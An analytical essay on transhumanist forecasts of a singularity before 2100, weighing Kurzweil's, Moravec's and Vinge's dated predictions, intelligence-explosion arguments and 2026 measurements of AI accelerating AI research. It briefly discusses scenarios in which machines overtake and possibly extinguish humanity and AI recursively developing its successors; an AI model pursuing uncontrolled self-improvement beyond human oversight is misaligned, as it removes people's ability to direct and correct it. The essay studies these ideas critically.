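# Transhumanist forecasts of a singularity before 2100, and whether the wish to avoid death explains them

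## What was predicted, by whom and for when

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. Since the 1980s several writers in or near the movement have forecast that this will happen in the twenty-first century, and some have named years. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google, expects a machine to match human intelligence by 2029 and a "singularity" around 2045. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots with human intellects by 2040. Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, argues that medicine can learn to repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up. Critics find the forecasts technically weak, and some also say the forecasters chose dates they could hope to live to see, because they do not want to die.

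### Three promises and how they connect

This literature makes three separate promises: machines cleverer than people, the reversal of ageing, and the copying of minds into computers.

The predictions about machines concern two levels of ability. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that matches people at all kinds of mental work. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. A "weakly superhuman" mind is roughly a human mind that runs very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind has thoughts that a human mind could not reach at any speed. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, given a thousand years of high-speed thinking, would ever arrive at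 a human insight.

The promise about ageing depends on longevity escape velocity, the condition in which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil estimates that a person who takes good care of their health today gets back about four months from medical progress for each year they live, a net loss of eight months. People could still be killed after reaching escape velocity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) promises that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. According to Nautilus, his 2024 book suggests that the first person to reach the age of 1,000 may already be alive.

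Mind uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer, in the hope that the person lives on there. Researchers call the technical programme whole brain emulation. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by the Extropy Institute, a Californian transhumanist group of the 1990s, describes two methods. One is to examine the brain's network finely enough to model every neuron numerically. The other is to replace the neurons gradually with tiny computers, so that consciousness is never interrupted and no duplicate appears. Both assume nanotechnology (machines with atomic precision), which did not exist when the group wrote.

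Kurzweil arranges the promises in a sequence. An extract from his 2024 book, which Kurzweil (2024) published as *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, sets out a series of "bridges". In the 2020s AI finds new drugs, and simulated patients begin to replace human trials. This does not cure ageing, but it keeps many people alive into the 2030s, when robots small enough to travel in the blood destroy pathogens and take over the work of failing organs. By the end of that decade people can largely overcome ageing. In the mid-2040s they start to back up their minds. (Whether the restored copy would be the same person is, Kurzweil says, a question for philosophy and not for science.)

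Each bridge only has to keep a person alive until the next one is ready. A believer therefore doesn't have to think that anyone can stop ageing now, and only has to expect to be alive and in decent health around 2030. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman subtitled an earlier book *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. The date for AI matters more than the others to anyone hoping to benefit, because if advanced AI arrives thirty years late, the treatments that depend on it probably will too.

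Superhuman AI lengthens lives only if somebody can direct it to that end, and only if better thinking can solve biological problems without decades of waiting to see what happens to patients. Vinge, who did as much as anyone to popularise the singularity, listed the physical extinction of the human race among its possible results. Life extension also doesn't necessarily depend on superhuman AI, since de Grey's programme of repairing bodily damage does not in principle require a machine smarter than a biologist.

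People who expect to die too soon can fall back on cryonics, which preserves a body or brain at low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. The Extropy Institute page reproduces a payoff table by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in which you live if you sign up and cryonics works, and die in every other case. A later editor of the page noted that the table closely resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because the bettor can only gain. The table omits the price of cryonics and, more seriously, any estimate of the chance that revival works.

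### What the word "singularity" covers

For forecasters, the singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Mathematicians use the word for a point where a quantity grows past every limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calls the term a metaphor and says that rates of change will stay finite.

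Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, finds three elements in all the careful accounts: acceleration, a break in history, and superintelligence. But Eden also finds that the accounts describe two quite different scenarios. In the first, machines overtake people, who may not survive. In the second, people merge with machines and become superintelligent, leaving disease and ageing behind. Vinge allowed for both routes and counted either as the singularity, because he considered superhuman intellect its essence. Kurzweil means the merger, which a person could reasonably hope for while fearing the first scenario.

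The definitions also affect the dates. Vinge expected superhuman machines shortly after human-level ones, and the end of the human era shortly after that. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, because he sets the singularity at 2045, when computing capacity reaches a chosen threshold. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, he expects each year's new computing capacity to roughly equal that of all living human brains in the early 2030s, but does not count this as a singularity. He waits until the yearly figure is a billion times larger. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should come at the second point rather than the first, and that seems right. With the same data, a lower threshold would have put the singularity in the 2030s.

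His description of the event has also changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical study, quotes him predicting a billionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045. In the 2024 book, minds grow "many millions-fold" by the same year.

The Extropians defined the singularity differently, as the moment of fastest progress, after which physical limits such as the speed of light slow things down again. They also observed that Vinge's singularity, the horizon past which nobody can say anything useful about the future, should recede as people approach it. If so, it is hard to see what a date for it would mean.

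### From Henry Adams to Kurzweil

The idea is older than the electronic computer. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), begins with the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. By 1909 he had extended the law to human thought and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was then about seventy, so he could not have hoped to live until that date.

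The word "singularity" comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" past which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann gave no year, and Vinge thought he had ordinary progress in mind rather than the creation of a superior intellect.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the name is still used for the process by which AI designs better AI. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth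 century.

Vinge gave the idea its present name in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He was already more certain that it would happen than how. Fisher and Severini report that he thought nobody could yet predict the technical process and that this was not important. Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he listed four routes (intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain) and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

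Moravec did the most to turn estimates of computing power into dates, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) is his account of how those dates changed. In the early 1970s he estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second, while the computers available to AI researchers managed a million. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, believed that existing machines were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing, so colleagues found Moravec's figure terribly pessimistic. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in ten years. By the end of the decade, with no such effort in sight, he allowed about twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised the requirement to ten trillion operations per second and stopped counting on special funding. He expected ordinary price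 declines to put that much power into a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement tenfold again, but computing had also become cheaper faster than he had expected, so the date stayed at about 2030, now for a $1,000 machine.

Moravec gave a reason for each of these changes. The dates are also only for hardware, and a computer can be fast enough without yet being intelligent. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) addressed this gap with the empirical claim that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He still seems to have allowed some time for the software, since in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* he predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities for 2040.

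The hope of escaping death had come to the movement from a different source. The anthropologist Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay was about spiritual development and did not mention machines. Cryonics began with Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who started thinking about death and science in hospital after he was wounded in the Second World War. He published a story about freezing and immortality in 1948 and made the practical case in *The Prospect of Immortality* in the 1960s. His circle attracted space enthusiasts, biologists and, eventually, computer scientists. The futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, taught and wrote in the same spirit and was placed in cryonic storage in 2000.

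These lines of thought met in California, where Max More and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. A group called the Extropians grew around it and discussed cryonics, life extension, uploading and AI together. Their "most common guess" for the near edge of the singularity was about 2035. The philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and de Grey later moved his research organisation, the SENS Foundation, to Silicon Valley. So the wish to outlive the body came before most of the forecast dates, but Good and Vinge reached their forecasts by thinking about computers.

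In his first book, written in the late 1980s, Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence sometime in the first half of the twenty-first century. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge who converses by text cannot tell it from a person. In 2005 he added intermediate dates, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, effective software models would follow by the mid-2020s, and a machine would pass the test by the end of that decade. He has a bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test. In his 2024 book he keeps 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity.

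### The headline forecasts

| Forecaster | Born | Made in | Forecast | Date foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1838 | 1909 | Progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" | By 2025 |
| I. J. Good | 1916 | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1944 | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Hans Moravec | 1948 | 1988 | Hardware to match the brain for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
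| Hans Moravec | 1948 | 1999 | Robots as humanity's "evolutionary heirs" | 2040s |
| Extropians | – | about 1998 | Near edge of the singularity | About 2035 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 1999 | Human-level AI (Turing test) | By 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 2024 | Longevity escape velocity, for the most diligent | About 2030 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 2024 | Ageing largely overcome | End of the 2030s |
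| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 2024 | Backup of minds | Mid-2040s |

The table makes the forecasts look more alike than they are. Good gave a probability and Vinge a range, while Moravec's earlier entry concerns the price of a computer. Kurzweil has also been less precise about escape velocity than "about 2030" suggests, and elsewhere gives 2029 to 2035.

The dates forecast from 1988 onwards all fall before 2050, and the forecasters were mostly born in the 1940s. Kurzweil would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Ages like these prompted the writer Kevin Kelly to propose the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that hopeful technology forecasts fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

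Whether the forecasts are sound is a separate question from whether the wish to avoid death explains why people make and believe them. If somebody proved that Kurzweil settled on 2045 because he hoped to see it, the data on the price of computing would be no better or worse, and neither would the inference from cheap computing to superhuman minds. If a machine passes his test in 2029, he will have been right about the year, but he might still have believed in it mainly because he wanted to live.

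## Arguments from accelerating trends and self-improving machines

Two arguments support most forecasts of a singularity this century. Kurzweil projects the falling price of computing forward to the point when an ordinary machine has the power of a brain. Good and Vinge argue that a machine able to design machines would start a process its makers could not control. A forecast like "2045" needs both arguments, because only the first gives a date and only the second gives a reason to expect anything dramatic to happen.

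### From the price of computing to a date

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology evolves and that each stage of an evolving process supplies better tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. His best evidence is a plot of the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines, from the equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. The time this measure took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the end of the century.

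The usual objection is that exponential trends end, just as rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until they have eaten all the food. Kurzweil agrees that every particular technology levels off, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But the transistors on a chip were the fifth technology in his plot, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology reached its limits, engineers moved to another. Fisher and Severini quote his phrase for the result, "a cascade of S-curves", whose overall shape is exponential even though no single curve in it is. This is a good answer to the objection, but it rests on only four transitions, and nothing guarantees that the next technology will be ready when the present one levels off.

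Kurzweil adds a small mathematical model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and this knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too, and the result is a "double exponential". (The solution Kurzweil prints for this case has the square of time in the exponent, which is slower than the double exponential that his assumptions actually imply.)

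To get dates, he fits a curve to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000 this gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. He estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The curve reaches that figure late in 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains in 2049.

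Kurzweil says that errors in the brain estimate shift the dates only a little, and the arithmetic supports this. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he thinks, his curve reaches that level in 2032. The growth rate matters much more. Going from 2.5 billion to 2 × 10^16 takes about 23 doublings, so a $1,000 machine matches one brain in 2023 if speed doubles every year and in 2046 if it doubles every two years. Matching ten billion brains takes another 33 doublings, which would be complete by 2056 at the yearly pace but not until 2112 at the two-year pace. Whether the larger milestone falls within this century therefore depends on the growth rate, which has varied by a factor of three in Kurzweil's own data.

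Kurzweil accepts that none of this produces software, which he favours getting by copying the design of the brain. He argues that scanners are also improving exponentially, and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells will map the brain from inside. The 2001 version of his argument is weakest here, because a detailed map of the brain does not explain how it works, and he offers no trend line for understanding.

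### Machines that design machines

Good's intelligence explosion needs no trend line. It needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out as premises, writing AI for a human-level machine, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for a superintelligence:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
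3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The most careful version of the argument therefore does not show that a singularity will happen before 2100, and forecasts of that date need other support.

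Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. For the second, he expects people to build AI by a method they can extend. If they train it, for instance, they can probably improve the training and run it for longer. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is Good's chain of machines that design better machines. For the chain to lead to much greater intelligence, each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If it brings less, the gains may dwindle.

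Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sorts the defeaters that Chalmers discusses, meaning the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. Some are structural, such as diminishing returns or a ceiling on intelligence. Others are events or choices: a disaster, a deliberate ban, or people not wanting to go on. The abilities that explode may also not be the ones people care about. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. Vinge had a reason to doubt that disinclination would prevent the singularity at all. Fisher and Severini point out that his 1993 paper made competition one of the mechanisms that drive the singularity, because anyone who holds back expects a rival to go ahead.

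The best-known calculation of how fast machines could improve themselves comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Hutter quotes. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of work by researchers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. Ten doublings, which make the computers about a thousand times faster, finish just before the end of the fourth year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so in principle all further doublings also happen within the four years.

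Hutter expects physics to prevent a literal infinity, but he also thinks present computers are so far from the physical limits that stopping there would hardly reassure anyone who dislikes the prospect. A more practical problem is that the calculation counts only the thinking needed to make a faster computer. Factories, deliveries and experiments don't speed up because the people planning them think faster, and if any of these steps keeps its old duration, the intervals in the series stop shrinking when they reach that duration.

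### Three curves through the same points

Walsh (2016) begins *The Singularity May Never Be Near* with a mathematical objection. An exponential function such as 2^t is finite at every moment, while a hyperbolic function such as 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. Many people who forecast a singularity have evidence, at most, for exponential growth. Yudkowsky's halving series is an example of hyperbolic growth. A logistic curve, the S-shape that Kurzweil accepts for single technologies, also starts out almost exponentially but then levels off towards a ceiling.

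Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth are very hard to tell apart from early data. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years fits the exponential 2^(t/10), the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/20) and the logistic curve 10/(1 + 9 × (2/3)^(t/5)), which has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
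| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 2.73 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20.0 | 3.42 |
| 20 | 4.00 | infinite | 3.60 |
| 50 | 32.0 | – | 8.65 |

During the first ten years the curves differ by at most about 7 per cent, so an observer whose measurements are off by 10 per cent couldn't tell them apart. By year 20 one of them has become infinite. The exponential and logistic curves are still less than 4 per cent apart in year 15.

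The latest measurements of AI are too imprecise to show whether progress is accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From o1 to GPT-5, the length doubled about every 3.7 months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time over the following six months could have been anything from 1.3 to 8 months, a range that includes a slowdown, steady exponential growth and an explosion.

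A better test is to fit each curve to the older data and see which one best predicts the newer data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI capability, using straight lines and hyperbolas among other curves, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. This is evidence against a levelling-off so far, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, since a logistic curve also accelerates until its midpoint.

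How fast AI appears to improve also depends on the choice of scale. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence by its logarithm. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does when each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" therefore depends partly on which test the speaker chooses. The problem is especially serious for Kurzweil's claim that this century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000, because nobody has a unit of progress.

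Kurzweil's 2005 book tries to avoid this problem by counting milestones, and its charts include a list of 28, from the Big Bang to the internet, that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same list in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). The paper assumes that all 28 milestones are equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period after it. The complexity added is then the inverse of the gap before the next milestone. An exponential and a logistic curve fit these values about equally well, except for the most recent one, which the exponential overshoots. The logistic curve puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential put the next five in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis saw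 none of those five and concludes that change is now at its peak and will slow down.

This depends on very little data. Modis places the last five milestones at about 1461, 1777, 1900, 1950 and 1995, which leaves gaps of 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, and only the last gap breaks the pattern of rapid shrinking. If his sources had counted the microprocessor of 1971 as a milestone, the 45 years would have split into 21 and 24, and the gaps would have kept shrinking for another step. Something important may also have happened since 1995. Modis suggests that a cluster of achievements including AI could be the milestone of 2033, so someone who prefers the exponential can say that this milestone has already arrived.

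The same looseness weakens Kurzweil's use of the list, probably more. People remember recent events in finer detail than old ones, so a list of milestones tends to get denser towards the time of writing, even if the pace of change is constant. Hutter, who takes the singularity seriously, also warns about data selection in Kurzweil's plots, and credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the point. The milestone charts are weak evidence for either side. The price of computing is much better, because anyone can check what a machine cost and how fast it ran.

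### Whether each step is harder than the last

Curve-fitting can't settle the matter, so the argument has to be about causes. Suppose intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own level raised to some power p, and the first doubling takes two years. If p is 1, every doubling takes two years, and ten take twenty. If p is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and ten take about 150 years. If p is 1.5, each takes 0.71 times as long, ten take less than seven years, and the curve becomes infinite soon afterwards. The value of p depends on how much cleverer researchers speed up progress and how much harder problems slow it down. The third premise in Chalmers's argument is roughly the assumption that p is at least 1.

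Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the opposite prediction in 2011. In a passage that Walsh quotes, they describe a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They expected this to slow progress in understanding human cognition in particular, and therefore in developing the software that Kurzweil's forecast depends on.

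Kurzweil replied the same month in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that the brain can't contain more inborn design than the genome that builds it, and that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concerns the brain. That is smaller than many commercial programs. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing an optimisation problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after fifteen years. Better machines contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

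The algorithm example is a fair point, though it is only one example. The genome argument is less convincing because the genome's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to work out what it does. Even a short genome can be very hard to interpret if its effects depend on the chemistry of every cell and on years of growth.

Both sides of this dispute assumed that human-level software would come from understanding the brain, but the companies that now lead the field trained large neural networks on data instead. By Lee's figures, the length of the programming tasks that models could complete rose from four minutes to about 12 hours in three years. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, which matters a great deal for mind uploading, but it did not stop people from building capable machines that they only partly understand.

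Walsh gives a more general version of the worry. If each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before, even an infinite number of generations only doubles the original intelligence, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. This is correct, but shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. Whether diminishing returns rule out very large improvements therefore depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

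Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of the hypothesis have never shown this. He describes the hypothesis as the view that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he finds its growth assumptions undersupported. He criticizes Nick Bostrom, among others. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the rate of improvement as effort divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to being improved. If intelligence doubles every 18 months under constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to the system's power. If the system also supplies the effort, growth becomes proportional to the square of intelligence. In the terms used above, p is 2 and the curve is a hyperbola.

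Thorstad objects, according to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that recalcitrance seems to have been rising, since computers have become exponentially faster for fifty years while the resulting gains in intelligence have shrunk. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues describe a similar trend in hardware research, estimating that by 2014 it took about 18 times as much research effort to keep chips improving at the same pace as it had in the early 1970s.

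The best reply to Thorstad is that the chips did keep improving, because companies paid for 18 times the effort. Human research staffs are slow and expensive to expand. If machines do the research, effort grows with their number and speed, and that growth could easily exceed an 18-fold rise in difficulty over four decades. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue similarly that growth can still explode if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* sets their reply against the evidence of falling research productivity, which seems to weaken such forecasts severely.

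Thorstad is right about the burden of proof. A claim this large needs a demonstration, and nobody had demonstrated that p exceeds 1. But he has not shown that p is below 1 when machines do the research. History before the 2020s could hardly have shown this, because machines were not yet doing research.

Walsh's other arguments vary in strength. He points out, as Vinge did with his example of the dog, that thinking faster isn't the same as thinking better. This weakens forecasts that rely on processor speed alone, but not Good's argument, because Good's machine produces better designs. Walsh also doubts that human-level intelligence is a special threshold after which growth takes off. Defenders of the threshold answer that people are the only creatures able to design intelligent machines. Walsh replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, because people may not be clever enough to build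 the machine that starts the process. Here too, the practical threshold is the ability to do AI research, which is narrower than "human level" and which a company can test.

Walsh also argues that no computer can solve some problems, and that others need so many more steps as they get larger that a faster computer hardly helps. If a problem of size n needs 2^n steps, a machine a thousand times faster can only handle a problem about ten larger in the same time. These limits rule out omniscience, but they apply to humans too, and a machine could be far more capable than any human without solving problems that nothing can solve. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years of 2016. He doubted that there would be runaway growth, and thought people might have to program much of the superhuman ability "painfully ourselves".

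### What AI did for AI research in 2026

Walsh considered it one of his strongest arguments that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. In 2016 he could say that deep learning had improved speech recognition without improving deep learning itself. That had changed by 2026, when Anthropic was asking each new model to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026), Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview raised it about 52-fold in April 2026.

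Most research is less tidy than that test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent. The share varied widely by type of work, and was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 per cent of AI research and development work at Anthropic and taking part in more than 90 per cent. If that 26 per cent took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For research to go much faster than that, AI has to speed up the people who do the rest of the work.

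AI seems to have sped up AI development at Anthropic. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

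METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the most direct evidence so far that the feedback in Good's argument exists, but it has large gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate, comes from Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. Employees who used the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times normal. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated that as very weak evidence because the employees answered informal polls with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to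 the same degree.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, published a few weeks earlier, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI already wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the details. DeepMind's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, against 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase was not statistically significant. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed human correction. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind put down to more investment and computing power.

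In a November interview with the *Financial Times*, summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* (2026), the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster development of Gemini to advances in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its successors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since the 30 per cent rise that DeepMind couldn't distinguish from chance may still have been real, and Google had released another model in the meantime. But the report included numbers, while the interview was an executive's account of a success, so the report is better evidence of how large the effect was at the time.

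Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, which bears on both Kurzweil's argument and Good's. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports some of the data. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their basic training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were also nearly equal at predicting text, but scored 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from later training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success.

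If methods matter this much, forecasters can't use the price of computing alone to predict when human-level AI will arrive. The same finding supports the case for an intelligence explosion, because machines could start improving methods at once, without waiting for factories to build better hardware. They would still need computers for their experiments, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

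Faster progress doesn't by itself prove feedback, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90 per cent, to April 2024, roughly when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering, a method invented by people. A laboratory that doubles its pace once and then holds it is still growing exponentially, only more steeply. An explosion requires the pace to keep doubling at ever shorter intervals, and the measurements of 2026 are too few and too noisy to show whether it will.

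## How earlier forecasts turned out

Kurzweil has published dated forecasts since the 1980s, and enough of the dates have passed for other people to check them. He puts his accuracy at 86 per cent, a panel of volunteers put it at 42 per cent, and one strict reader put it at 7 per cent. The scorers used partly different lists, but they disagreed more about what counted as a forecast and what counted as a success.

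### Four audits of one forecaster

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 forecasts for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up his 86 per cent accuracy rate. He used "essentially correct" for forecasts he expected to come true within the next year or two. He defends this category with his bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033, he argues, he will lose the money, but his view of the future will still have been more accurate than that of critics who think it will take centuries or never happen.

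This is a reasonable defence of a forecast made decades ahead. It works less well for ten-year forecasts about consumer electronics, because nearly everyone expected progress and the forecasts added little besides a date. Kurzweil also argued in 2010 that the book had specified decades, not years, yet he told Fortune (2017) that 78 per cent of the forecasts had been correct "exactly to the year".

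Ray Kurzweil was generous in marking his own predictions correct. He gave that grade to his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, citing evidence that included music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised a more independent test. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how he split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and gave each of nine volunteers the list in a different random order. One volunteer marked all 172 and the others marked as many as they could, giving 531 marks on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". The instructions, printed in Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), were to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and to give him no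 benefit of the doubt for ambiguous wording. Volunteers were also not to mark down obvious forecasts, so "computers will get faster" would have counted in full. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, could choose its statements and marked more harshly.

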